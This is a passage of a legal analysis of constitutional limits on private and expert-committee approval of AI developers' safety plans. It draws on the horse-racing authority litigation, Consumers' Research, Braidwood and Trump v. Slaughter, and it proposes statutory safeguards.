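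This passage seems more permissive than the D.C. Circuit's warning in the telephone switch case that an agency may not rubber-stamp outside advice. Kagan was describing the constitutional minimum, while the D.C. Circuit was deciding what an agency may do when its statute is silent. An agency that signs whatever its delegate sends could therefore satisfy the Constitution and still violate its own statute.

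The reach of the say-so passage is uncertain. A lawyer defending a more powerful delegate will quote it alone, and an opponent will answer that the company in the case only did arithmetic. The opponent's reading seems too narrow if the delegate only makes recommendations, because the producers' boards in *Adkins* proposed prices, which takes more than arithmetic. That reading is much stronger if the delegate's decision takes effect before the government acts.

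Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately to question whether the private nondelegation doctrine exists as an independent rule. She saw nothing in the Constitution's text that bars delegation to private parties outright, and she cited recent scholarship that finds little support for such a bar in history or precedent. If her view prevailed, challengers would have to rely on due process, the appointment rules or the public nondelegation doctrine instead. For now it is one Justice's view, and the lower courts must apply the doctrine as Kagan stated it.

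### The horse-racing statute

Thirty-eight state regimes governed American horse racing until 2020, when Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act. The Act put a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, oversees the Authority.

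The Authority's founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the Act passed. Its board has nine members, five from outside the industry and four from within it, and the government appoints none of them. Fees from the industry fund the Authority. Anyone who wants to take part in covered races must register with it and agree to follow its rules, which override state law.

The Authority drafts all the rules, including those for its own investigations and penalties. The FTC publishes each draft for comment and must approve or disapprove it within sixty days. Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any draft that was "consistent" with the statute and with rules already in force, even if it disagreed with the policy. When members of the public complained about the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view.

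The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana, held in 2022 that this arrangement left a private body with the last word on federal law. Congress responded within the year by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules as it finds necessary or appropriate.

The amendment did not change enforcement. The Authority can still investigate, issue subpoenas (orders to hand over evidence), impose penalties and sue in federal court for an injunction. For doping cases, it must contract the work out to another private organisation. A person the Authority penalises can ask for fresh review by an administrative law judge (a federal hearing official) and then by the FTC. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

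Federal appeals courts soon disagreed about the amended Act. The Sixth Circuit upheld it in 2023. The Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking arrangement in July 2024 but struck down the enforcement provisions. In September 2024 a divided panel of the Eighth Circuit agreed with the Sixth. On 30 June 2025, three days after it decided *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court vacated all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider, without deciding which of them was right.

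### Two courts on the same Act

The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again on 17 December 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan, again declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional. Both courts agree that the Authority is subordinate to the FTC in rulemaking, because since 2022 the FTC has been able to change any rule it disagrees with on policy grounds.

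The challengers in both cases replied, fairly, that a rule the FTC dislikes might pass the consistency check and stay in force for months while the FTC goes through the slow procedure for amending it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that filed a brief in the litigation, similarly objects in its post *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the Authority's rules bind people until the FTC chooses to change them.

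Both courts thought that the FTC could close this gap, for example by postponing the date on which new rules take effect. Duncan added that the amendment had made the consistency check stricter, because each new draft must be consistent with rules that the FTC now controls. He conceded that the FTC does not appoint the Authority's board or approve its budget, whereas the FCC does both for its administrator, but he thought the FTC's final say over every rule outweighed that.

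On enforcement the courts part ways:

| Question | Sixth Circuit, December 2025 | Duncan for the Fifth Circuit, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is later review of penalties enough? | Yes, because the FTC can reverse any penalty and can suspend it first | No, because the private body has already investigated, charged and fined |
| Could the FTC tighten its control by rule? | Yes, it could even require permission for every enforcement action | No, because an agency cannot rewrite the powers Congress assigned |
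| May the Authority sue on its own? | Undecided, since it has never done so | No, because the FTC has no role before or after the suit |
| Does the facial challenge succeed? | No, because some uses of the powers are plainly valid | Yes, because every use starts from a power in the wrong hands |

The disagreement over review is about when private action begins to count as enforcement. For the Sixth Circuit, the Authority's decision is not final until the FTC has had a chance to review it afresh, so no penalty takes "final effect" unless the FTC allows it. Duncan looks at everything that happens before that review. In his example, a city lets a club of car enthusiasts run radar guns, stop drivers and write tickets, and anyone would say that the club enforces the speed limit even though the police department reviews the fines afterwards.

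One of his real examples is a veterinarian who forgot to clear two buckets of a newly banned substance out of his trailer. Two weeks after the ban took effect, private investigators searched the trailer and found them. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for fourteen months, although it accepted that he had bought the substance long before the ban and had not tried to use it on a horse. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review the case. When people settle instead, no official decides whether they broke the rules. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

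Each side can draw on *Consumers' Research*. Kagan found the FCC's administrator subordinate partly because the FCC could review its decisions afresh, and the FTC has the same power over the Authority. But the administrator's projections had no practical effect until the FCC acted, whereas the Authority's penalties take effect immediately unless someone suspends them. The Sixth Circuit's account is most persuasive when the FTC does suspend the penalty, but it tends to call sanctions "proposed" as if suspension were the normal course. Duncan has the better reading of the 2025 decision on this point.

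Duncan's argument about the FTC's rulemaking power is more open to doubt. The Sixth Circuit says the FTC could by rule require, for example, a higher burden of proof, free lawyers for suspects, or FTC consent before any investigation. In September 2025 the Authority itself proposed a rule that would require the FTC's approval for subpoenas and lawsuits. Duncan answers that Congress gave the Authority these powers without that condition. Elsewhere in the Act, for deceptive sales of horses, Congress let the Authority only "recommend" that the FTC take action, so it knew how to reserve enforcement for the FTC when it wanted to.

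The challengers in the Sixth Circuit also cited a Supreme Court precedent that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by promising to use its power sparingly. Sutton thought the precedent did not apply, because it concerns an agency that tries to supply the guiding principle that Congress left out. If Congress has given the FTC power to control the Authority, the FTC is using a power the statute already grants, not repairing a defect in the statute. He also thought that judges should prefer a reading that keeps an Act constitutional, particularly after Congress has amended it to meet a court's objection.

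### The weight of a facial challenge

Much of the conflict depends on whether the plaintiffs brought facial or as-applied challenges. A facial challenge attacks a statute in all its applications, and the challenger must show that "no set of circumstances exists under which the Act would be valid". An as-applied challenge attacks only what the government, or its delegate, did to one person. Both courts use the same strict test for facial challenges, yet they reached opposite results.

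The Sixth Circuit easily found a situation in which the provisions could be validly applied. If a camera films a jockey whipping a horse too hard, the Authority needs no subpoena or search, and the only question is the size of the penalty, which the FTC can review in full before it takes effect. One such situation is enough to defeat a challenge to the provisions as a whole. People with stronger objections to how the provisions are applied to them may bring their own suits. The court pointed to a 2024 decision in which the D.C. Circuit stopped a private securities regulator from expelling a firm before any federal review, because a firm that has closed gains little from winning later.

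Duncan thought this missed the complaint. The plaintiffs objected to the Act giving enforcement to a private body, not to particular searches or excessive fines. In his view, that defect exists however mild the enforcement is. The Sixth Circuit accepts that some structural defects work this way, since it says an improperly appointed official may not exercise even modest power. The dispute is whether a weakly supervised private body resembles that official, or whether supervision is a matter of degree that a court can judge only case by case.

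Duncan accepts some gaps in supervision. When the plaintiffs complained that a bad rule might apply before the FTC could amend it, he told them to wait for a real case. He objects to private searches and lawsuits because the FTC has no statutory power to stop them, whereas it can delay a rule. His objection to lawsuits is the hardest to answer because the Act gives the FTC no part in them. The Sixth Circuit barely addresses it, noting that the Authority has never filed a lawsuit and that the proposed rule might resolve the problem, and leaves the question undecided.

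The Sixth Circuit also did not decide whether subordination to an agency is always enough, because the parties agreed that it was. A future litigant could argue that some powers are too governmental to give to any private body, however closely an agency supervises it.

The due process claim failed even in the Fifth Circuit. Citing *Carter Coal*, the horsemen argued that the Act let self-interested people regulate their competitors. Duncan rejected this because the Act bars officials of the industry's organisations and people with a financial interest in the horses from serving on the board or as independent committee members. The horsemen had offered only biographies of some members and no evidence that any had such an interest. These conflict-of-interest rules did not save the enforcement provisions, which the court held violated the separation of powers.

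### Where the litigation stands

The losing sides in the Sixth and Fifth Circuit cases have both asked the Supreme Court for review. Oklahoma and its allies petitioned against the Sixth Circuit's ruling in May 2026, and the Court gave the other side until 28 August to respond (*Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026, No. 25-1325). Two petitions, Nos. 26-199 and 26-201, come from the Fifth Circuit case. In one, the United States argues that the Fifth Circuit misapplied the private nondelegation doctrine, ignored the limits on facial challenges and misread the FTC's powers.

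All three petitions were pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A fourth, No. 26-332, concerns whether the Authority's directors needed a constitutional appointment. In mid-September, the tracking site Supreme Court Report used a statistical model to put the chance that the Court would take it at 28%, compared with 4.1% for an ordinary paid petition. The Court may have acted on any of the four since.

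The Eighth Circuit's 2024 judgment in favour of the Act no longer stands, and the court had issued no new decision when the Fifth Circuit ruled on 11 June 2026. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, written after that ruling, describes the new decision as still pending and suggests that the Supreme Court might wait for it. The Act remains in effect, although an injunction limits the Authority's enforcement in Louisiana.

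Until the Supreme Court resolves the split, a law that lets a private body only make recommendations is constitutionally secure across the country. A law that lets the body's decisions take effect before an agency has acted is more likely to be upheld in Kentucky than in Texas.

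## Whether interim approval by a private body stays within that limit

No court has ruled on interim approval of a safety plan, so predictions about version C are inferences from cases about coal, telephone subsidies and horse racing. Assume that Congress has written version C into the statute, so that a private assessor's approval lets the developer deploy from day 31 and lapses on day 120 unless the regulator confirms it. An opponent could attack the scheme in four steps:

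1. An interim approval has legal effect, because it permits a deployment that the statute otherwise bars.
2. It takes effect before the regulator has decided anything about the plan.
3. A private decision may have legal effect only if a public agency has consented to it first.
4. Version C is therefore unconstitutional.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The premise about prior consent is the most doubtful, and the outcome mostly depends on it.

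### Whether a permission is government power

A defender of version C could first argue that an approval doesn't govern anyone. The coal producers in *Carter Coal* set working hours for their rivals, and the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority fines people, but an assessor that approves a plan only lifts a restriction that the developer wants lifted.

But an assessor that can lift a ban can also leave it in place, and a developer that is refused loses up to three months of sales. A mistaken approval exposes the public to the risks that the statute exists to control. The separation-of-powers objection doesn't require a burden, because it concerns who holds the power. Duncan lists investigating, searching, sanctioning and suing as executive functions and doesn't mention granting permission. But he also cites a Supreme Court statement that interpreting a law in order to carry it out is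 "the very essence" of executing it, and an assessor does this when it decides whether a plan meets the statutory standard.

The lack of a direct burden matters more for who can sue. A member of the public who fears a badly assessed model would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require, though a developer would find it easier. Duncan let the horsemen sue without waiting for a penalty, partly because they already had to accept the Authority's rules and agree to cooperate with its searches. Developers that must submit their plans to an assessor could make a similar argument before any assessor refused approval.

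A drafter could weaken the premise by having Congress grant the permission itself. The statute might let any developer deploy a model for 90 days if an accredited laboratory reports that the model scores below a fixed level on named tests. *Currin*, the tobacco case, gives more support to a law of that kind than to one that has the laboratory judge the whole plan.

### Whether general oversight counts as consent

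On day 31 the regulator has made no decision about the plan, but it has already written the rules that assessors must follow and licensed this assessor, and it can revoke any approval. A defender of interim approval could argue that this amounts to consent in advance.

The federal government defends the racing statute in a similar way in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues), which the Justice Department filed with the Supreme Court in August 2026. The brief divides the FTC's control into a front end, which is its power over the Authority's rules, and a back end, which is its fresh review of penalties.

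A licence adds control over the assessor itself. According to *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons, the Fifth Circuit contrasted the FTC with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, a private regulator of stockbrokers. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, deregister FINRA and remove its directors, while the FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. An AI regulator that licensed assessors could have all three. But the regulator would still be consenting to an assessor before knowing which plans the assessor will approve.

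The power to revoke is the closest the regulator comes to consenting to a particular approval. If officials know about an approval and don't revoke it, they have arguably accepted it. But they would need to know about it before it took effect, and version C doesn't guarantee that.

In the government's brief, Sauer and colleagues respond to the complaint that a bad racing rule binds people while the FTC works to abrogate it. They answer that the rule took effect only because the FTC had already approved it. Version C is weaker on this point because its interim period begins before any official act. The original racing statute did allow "interim" rules for good cause, but, as the Sixth Circuit recounts, Congress gave the power to make them to the FTC.

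The more discretion the regulator's rules leave to the assessor, the less general oversight can probably substitute for the regulator's own decision. If the rules state which test scores qualify a model for interim deployment, the regulator has practically made the decision and the assessor reports the result. But when a plan need only "adequately" address catastrophic risk, the regulator has agreed to accept the assessor's judgement without knowing what it will be.

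### Whether consent has to come first

The premise about prior consent draws on *Consumers' Research*, the 2025 telephone subsidy case. Kagan wrote that it is "sufficient" if private recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's consent. Prior consent is therefore one way to keep a private body subordinate, but it may not be the only one. The test she applied requires the private body to be subordinate to an agency with "authority and surveillance" over it, and has no express timing requirement.

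The Sixth Circuit's version of the test also leaves room for interim approval by a private body. In the government's summary, a private body may help an agency that "retains ultimate authority" over how the law is carried out, and an agency can have ultimate authority without acting first. Under the aviation statute, for example, private designees may issue certificates that the FAA can reconsider later. If the agency's prior consent were always necessary, that provision would be invalid too, so a court would probably hesitate to adopt such a rule.

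Duncan comes much closer to the opponent's premise. He requires an agency to keep "the discretion to approve, disapprove, or modify" what the private body does, and he objects that the Authority can investigate, search and fine without the FTC's approval. His formula does not say when the agency must use its discretion, but his rejection of later review strongly suggests that it must do so before the private body's action takes effect.

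A 2024 D.C. Circuit decision about FINRA suggests a middle position. Suhr (2026), in *Brief of the National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association as Amicus Curiae*, cites it to argue that a private regulator may not suspend anyone before a government agency has reviewed the case. He represents the horsemen who won in the Fifth Circuit and reads the decision broadly. The Sixth Circuit reads it more narrowly, as a response to the irreversible harm of expelling a firm.

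On the Sixth Circuit's reading, prior consent is necessary when later review would come too late to undo the harm. Applied to version C, this would allow interim approval for models the developer can still switch off, but not for models whose weights it publishes. This middle position is an inference, but it fits more of the cases than a rule that always requires prior consent.

Suhr argues that courts should look at the type of function rather than the amount of supervision. Only the government could perform sovereign functions, while private bodies could perform proprietary ones, roughly the tasks of a business or property owner. He traces the distinction to the founding-era controversy over the Bank of the United States. If permission to deploy a dangerous model is a sovereign function, and it is hard to see how it could be anything else, version C would fail that test however much oversight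 it included. The Sixth Circuit left that approach open.

### Version C in the Fifth and Sixth Circuits

The Fifth Circuit would probably strike down version C. Duncan asked whether the FTC could overrule the Authority's decisions to investigate or charge, and whether the Authority needed approval before it acted. Version C does better than the racing statute on the first question, because the regulator could revoke an approval on the day it was given. It does no better on the second, because the public could have been using the model for 89 days by the time the regulator reviewed the plan. Duncan objected to the same kind of late review in the racing statute.

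His point about settlements, which end without an official decision, would also apply here. A developer that replaced its model on day 100 might have had only a private approval for the model's entire deployment. Because every interim approval starts with a private decision, he would probably hold the provision invalid on its face.

The FTC sees each draft racing rule before it takes effect and can delay it, but Version C gives the regulator no similar chance to intervene. This difference weakens any defense of Version C based on the gaps in rulemaking oversight that he tolerated.

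The Sixth Circuit would more likely uphold the scheme on its face. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes Sutton as saying that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision and lacks the final say". An assessor under version C has less of a final say than the Authority, because its interim approval ends unless the regulator confirms it, while the Authority's penalty stands if the FTC declines to review it.

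To defeat a facial challenge, the government would need only one valid application. It could describe an assessor that approves a low-risk model based on a few repeatable tests, and a regulator that repeats them the next day. Sauer and colleagues argue similarly that because an official can rewatch the video of the jockey, the Authority's finding is "in practical effect" a recommendation. The comparison is imperfect because the FTC can suspend a penalty before it does any harm, whereas deployment may begin before the regulator has looked at the assessor's tests.

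A challenge to a particular approval or refusal could still succeed in the Sixth Circuit, especially if the developer had published the model's weights. The regulator could reduce that risk by adopting a rule that approvals for models with published weights need its consent. The FTC did something comparable on 19 December 2025, two days after the Sixth Circuit ruled, when it approved the rule requiring the Authority to get its permission for subpoenas and lawsuits. The Fifth Circuit still struck down the enforcement provisions six months later.

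### Versions A, B and D

The same reasoning gives these probable results for all four versions. The results for version A rest on settled law, and the others are inferences of varying strength.

| Version | Private decisions with effect before an official acts | Sixth Circuit | Fifth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Advice** | None | Valid | Valid |
| **B. Ratification** | Refusals | Valid | Valid for approvals, doubtful for refusals without prompt review |
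| **C. Interim approval** | Approvals and refusals | Probably valid on its face | Probably invalid |
| **D. Deemed approval** | Refusals, and approvals if silence isn't an official act | Probably valid | Uncertain |

The argument's first premise does not hold for Version A, because advice has no legal effect. The producers' boards in *Adkins* gave this kind of advice on coal prices, and both courts in the horse-racing cases accept that precedent.

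Version B stays within the limit because no plan is approved until the regulator approves it. Under *Consumers' Research*, an official could adopt the delegate's approval after a very brief review. The stricter rule against rubber-stamping applies when the statute is silent, so it is less of a threat once Congress has expressly authorised the arrangement. Version B is more vulnerable on refusals. If the delegate's refusal stands until the regulator overrides it, a private decision keeps the ban in force in the meantime, and the developer needs a way to reach an official quickly.

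Whether Version D stays within the limit depends on whether the regulator's silence counts as a decision. The best precedent for saying it does is again the telephone subsidy scheme, which the Supreme Court upheld even though fourteen days of silence counted as approval. An official who has the file, can object and knows that silence means approval makes a choice by not objecting. Voters can blame the regulator for that choice, which partly meets Sutton's demand that those who govern "must be accountable to the People".

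However, the company in that case only applied a formula, so a lack of objections shows that nobody found a mistake. When nobody objects to a biological-risk threshold, it may be only because nobody read the plan. Neither racing court had to decide whether silence counts as approval, because the Authority's rules take effect only if the FTC actually approves them.

Version D may therefore be constitutionally safer than version C, even though it could let more plans through without study by an official. Under version D, the regulator can always stop a deployment before it starts. A legislature that combined the two versions would lose both this advantage and the protection of the expiry date.

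### An assessor that a competitor owns

If a rival developer owns the assessor and the assessor refuses a company's plan, that company stays out of the market while the rival sells its own model. The ruling in *Carter Coal* was a response to this danger.

The horsemen's due process claim failed partly because they lacked evidence of a financial conflict, which the ownership would supply here. If the refusal had legal effect, the company would probably win in either circuit, at least in its own case. A facial challenge would be harder unless the statute required or openly invited rivals to act as assessors, since the regulator could otherwise refuse to license them.

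In version A, the same assessor might survive a legal challenge, as the self-interested producers' boards in *Adkins* did. The regulator would still have good reason to discount the assessor's advice.

Due process offers much less protection if the assessor is too lenient. Several developers might jointly own an assessor that approves all their plans, and none of them would complain. The public would bear the risk without having lost "life, liberty, or property" in the constitutional sense. Only the separation-of-powers objection or the statute's own conflict-of-interest rules would apply to that arrangement.

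### A regulator with nobody able to re-review

A regulator may have all the legal powers it needs but no staff who can judge a plan. Under version C, it would then have to choose on day 120 between signing approvals it cannot evaluate and letting them all lapse. Letting them lapse would force developers to withdraw models regardless of their quality.

In a facial challenge this might make little difference, because the court would look at the powers Congress gave the regulator. In an as-applied challenge, the opponent could present evidence about practice, such as how many plans the regulator had re-examined and how often it had disagreed with an assessor. Suhr relies on this kind of record when he urges the Supreme Court to hear the horsemen's case, which went to trial, together with Oklahoma's, which a judge dismissed on the pleadings.

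Under version B the government would have a strong answer. Kagan refused to ask how freely the agency gave its approval, and her refusal probably protects an approval given with little information as well as one given in haste. Her reasoning doesn't extend to the first 89 days of version C, when there is no agency approval. In that period the regulator's only claim to control rests on its surveillance of the assessor and its power to revoke, and it can't use either intelligently without competent staff. Understaffing is therefore a greater legal risk for version C than for version B, even though it is the most likely reason for a legislature to choose version C.

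### A refusal that the developer cannot appeal for 90 days

Suppose the assessor refuses a plan on day 30 and the statute forbids any appeal until day 120. The government could argue that the developer has lost nothing and has merely missed an early start, because the statute barred deployment both before and after the refusal.

That reply is fairly strong if the regulator examines every plan by day 120, whatever the assessor decided. It is weak if the regulator examines only the plans that assessors have passed, because an assessor who refuses a plan has then decided the case, and the company spends the 90 days waiting for someone to reconsider it. It is weakest for a model already in use whose plan is up for renewal, because a refusal would take away an existing business, as in the FINRA case, and a smaller company might not survive until the appeal.

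The Fifth Circuit would probably find the rule invalid because a private body would control access to the market for three months and no official could intervene. The Sixth Circuit might leave the statute standing and let a developer that was refused approval sue over its own treatment. That court upheld the racing provisions partly because the FTC can suspend a penalty at once, but this statute would remove any comparable safeguard.

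Suspending the refusal wouldn't be enough for a developer with a new model, either, because the developer would still have no approval, whereas a person whose fine is suspended doesn't have to pay it for now. The regulator therefore needs the power to grant an interim approval itself.

### What would most improve the scheme's chances

Requiring an official's signature before day 31 would be the most effective change. If a named official had five working days to sign or refuse each interim approval, version C would become a fast form of version B. The developer would wait about a week longer, and the scheme would probably be valid in both circuits.

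If the legislature wants approvals to take effect without a signature, these features would help most, roughly in this order:

- **Reversible deployments only.** Interim approval would cover models that the developer can switch off, and would exclude publication of the weights.
- **Fixed tests.** The regulator would choose the tests and passing scores, so that the assessor had little discretion.
- **Notice and revocation.** The assessor would notify the regulator before an approval took effect, and the regulator could revoke it at any time for any reason.
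- **Expiry.** An approval would lapse unless the regulator confirmed it after examining the plan afresh.
- **Immediate appeal.** A refused developer could go straight to an official with power to grant interim approval.
- **Independence.** No developer could own or control an assessor.

These protections belong in the statute itself. The Sixth Circuit gave the FTC credit for controls it could create by rule, but Judge Duncan's opinion for the Fifth Circuit did not. Opponents of a national scheme will sue in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, if they can.

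## Expert committees and the rules on appointing officials

Much of the legal risk in version C arises because a private body decides before any official does. A legislature could avoid that by having a public committee of scientists and former officials issue the interim approvals. The private nondelegation doctrine would no longer apply, and most of the dispute over the horse-racing statute would become irrelevant. But the Constitution also restricts who may appoint people who hold government power, and a committee that could let companies deploy frontier models would have considerable power.

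### When a committee is part of the government

Under the three-part test from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), Amtrak counts as governmental because a statute created it, it serves a governmental purpose, and the government has permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Amtrak had rejected an artist's political billboard, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment applied to Amtrak even though its statute said it was not a government agency.

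In 2015 the Court considered a complaint from freight railways that Congress had let Amtrak, a supposedly private company, help write performance standards that affected them. It again held that Amtrak was governmental, this time for separation-of-powers purposes, and relied on a longer list of facts. The political branches define Amtrak's mission, specify many of its daily operations, supervise its budget and require it to be transparent. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lower courts now weigh such facts alongside the three elements of *Lebron*.

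A committee that Congress creates and whose members a cabinet secretary appoints would pass either version of the test. A mixed body is harder to classify. Suppose Congress asked an existing research institute to set up a nine-member panel and let the Secretary of Commerce choose four of the members. A court would probably treat the panel as private and apply the cases on private delegates, because the government would not control a majority and Congress would not have created the institute.

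A governmental committee would easily pass the intelligible principle test, so the harder questions concern appointments.

### Who is an officer and who may appoint one

The Appointments Clause in Article II of the Constitution governs the appointment of "Officers of the United States", who hold continuing positions established by law and exercise significant authority under federal law. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this test to the administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that they were officers, so their selection by agency staff was invalid. It ordered a new hearing before a different, properly appointed official. If an improperly appointed committee refused a developer's plan, the developer could presumably ask for a fresh decision too.

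The President must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may instead let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers. An inferior officer is roughly one whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises.

In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the judges who decide whether patents are valid had too much unreviewable power for inferior officers. The Secretary of Commerce appointed these judges but could dismiss them only for cause, and no superior in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Court fixed the problem by giving the head of the patent office authority to review those decisions, and it left the judges' protection from dismissal in place.

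These rules exclude some popular ways of filling expert committees. AI companies, universities and congressional leaders may suggest names, but they cannot appoint officers. The director of an office inside a department cannot appoint them either, because that director is not the department's head. If Congress put the AI regulator inside the Department of Commerce, the Secretary would have to make the appointments.

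### A task force whose ratings bind insurers

The closest precedent for a committee with real power is the Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). It concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, sixteen unpaid medical experts who grade services such as cancer screenings by the strength of the evidence for them. The grades were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover any service graded A or B at no cost to the patient. The Task Force has given those grades to more than 40 services.

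This change made the members officers, even though they were still part-time volunteers. Both sides agreed on that and disputed only whether the members were principal or inferior officers. Braidwood Management, a health and wellness business that insured its roughly 70 employees, objected to some of the required coverage and argued that the President and Senate should have appointed the members. The Fifth Circuit agreed, because the statute calls the members "independent" and protects them from political pressure as far as practicable, and the court did not see how a political appointee could supervise them.

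The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on two powers of the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

One of the Secretary's powers was to dismiss members at will. The Secretary appoints them, and a power to appoint normally includes a power to remove unless Congress clearly restricts it. The word "independent" was not a clear enough restriction. Kavanaugh thought it mainly meant that members should not act for the universities, hospitals and professional associations they came from.

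The other was the power to review grades before they bind anyone. Insurers have at least a year before they must cover a newly graded service, and during that time the Secretary can stop the grade from taking effect. The Secretary can also ask the members to reconsider, and replace them if they refuse. The Secretary needs only the discretion to review grades and does not have to examine every one.

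Braidwood objected that the Secretary could block an A or B grade but could not order the Task Force to give one. Kavanaugh replied that earlier cases had never required a power to compel. He added that withholding a grade was less worrying because insurers could still choose whether to cover the service.

The Secretary's power to appoint the members was also in doubt. The statute says only that the director of an agency within the department shall "convene" the Task Force, and until 2023 the director chose its members. The Secretary reappointed them all while the case was on appeal. The majority found that the Secretary had the power to appoint them by reading "convene" together with a 1966 reorganisation plan that transferred the director's functions to the Secretary. According to the majority's account of the dissent, Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch found no law giving the Secretary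 that power. An AI statute could prevent that argument with one sentence naming the department head as the appointing official.

### Interim approval by a public committee

The Task Force works much like version D, deemed approval. The experts give a judgement, a waiting period passes, and the judgement takes effect unless an official stops it. *Braidwood* therefore strongly supports version D if the delegate is a public committee whose members the department head can dismiss.

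The Affordable Care Act also has an example of version B. A separate committee recommends vaccines, but under a federal regulation its recommendations are not "in effect" for insurers until the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them. Members of such a committee probably are not officers if their judgements have no force until an official adopts them, but this is less certain if their refusals stand until someone overrides them.

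Under version C, the members would almost certainly be officers, because their approval would lift a statutory ban on day 31. It is less certain whether they could be inferior officers. Kavanaugh repeatedly emphasised that the Secretary could block a grade before it took effect, and version C gives the regulator no time to block an approval in the same way. An opponent could argue that a committee whose decision lets the public use a dangerous model for 89 days has too much power for its members to be inferior officers.

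The committee's members would probably be inferior officers if the regulator could revoke any approval at once and the department head could dismiss any member at will. The committee could not give a final approval, since its interim approval would lapse on day 120. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Court held that the members of a board that oversees company auditors were inferior officers because the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove them at will, even though they could take significant enforcement steps largely on their own.

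If the statute instead protected members from dismissal and barred the regulator from revoking an approval before day 120, the members would resemble the patent judges before the Court corrected that scheme, at least during the interim period. The safest course would be for the President to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them, but that could take longer than the approvals the committee was meant to speed up.

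*Braidwood* offers less support for letting a committee refuse plans. When the Task Force withholds a grade, an insurer may still cover the service, but when an AI committee refuses a plan, the developer cannot deploy. Kavanaugh's reason for worrying less about inaction does not apply to that refusal. The regulator should therefore be able to approve a plan that the committee has refused, which in version C would include giving interim approval.

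With those controls, a public committee could make version C considerably safer in the Fifth Circuit, where a private assessor would probably fail. Judge Duncan objected to later review because a private body had already used government power. Members of a public committee would be government officials, and superiors normally supervise such officials by reviewing their initial decisions afterward.

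### Protection from dismissal after *Slaughter*

A legislature might still want to protect the members from dismissal, so that an administration could not replace them to get a favoured company's plan approved. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes this legally riskier. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners.

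Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so the President must be able to remove people who exercise it. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, such as by making binding rules or deciding cases. Approving or refusing a safety plan under a statute that forbids deployment without approval would very likely count as exercising executive power. If the committee's members were principal officers, a rule against dismissing them without cause would probably be invalid.

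It is unsettled whether inferior officers can still be protected from removal. In *Perkins* (1886) the Court accepted such protection for an inferior officer appointed by a department head, and *Slaughter* neither overruled nor reaffirmed that case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the majority's logic does not obviously stop at principal officers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) raises another open question, whether the President could personally dismiss an inferior officer whom a department head appointed.

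On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal in *Trump v. Cook*, but it relied on the history of the early national banks. An AI committee has no comparable history. A committee that only gives advice has a better argument for protection, because Roberts left open the possibility of protecting bodies that exercise no executive power.

Protecting committee members from dismissal might not endanger the whole scheme. In earlier cases the Court struck down an invalid restriction on dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force. If it did the same here, the members would serve at will, which would make them more clearly inferior officers. But the committee would lack the independence the legislature wanted.

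Procedural rules may preserve some of that independence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. A statute could require two-thirds of an AI committee to support an interim approval. It could also require the committee to give written reasons, and its members to have relevant expertise and no financial ties. These rules would not stop an administration that was willing to replace every member. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all seventeen members of the vaccine committee.

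### Two committees that only advise

A legislature that values independent judgement more than speed can make the committee purely advisory. Two long-standing federal examples differ mainly in who chooses the cases the experts review.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examines nuclear power plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress gave it a statutory basis in 1957. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Commission appoints up to fifteen members for four-year terms, and the committee must review and report on applications to build and operate power reactors. Its reports are public, except for classified material. The Commission then makes its own decision and can approve a reactor over the committee's objections, though it would find it awkward to ignore a serious one.

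The statutory duty also gives the committee some protection from the executive branch. A May 2025 executive order directed the Commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus its reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. The order could not abolish the reviews Congress had made compulsory.

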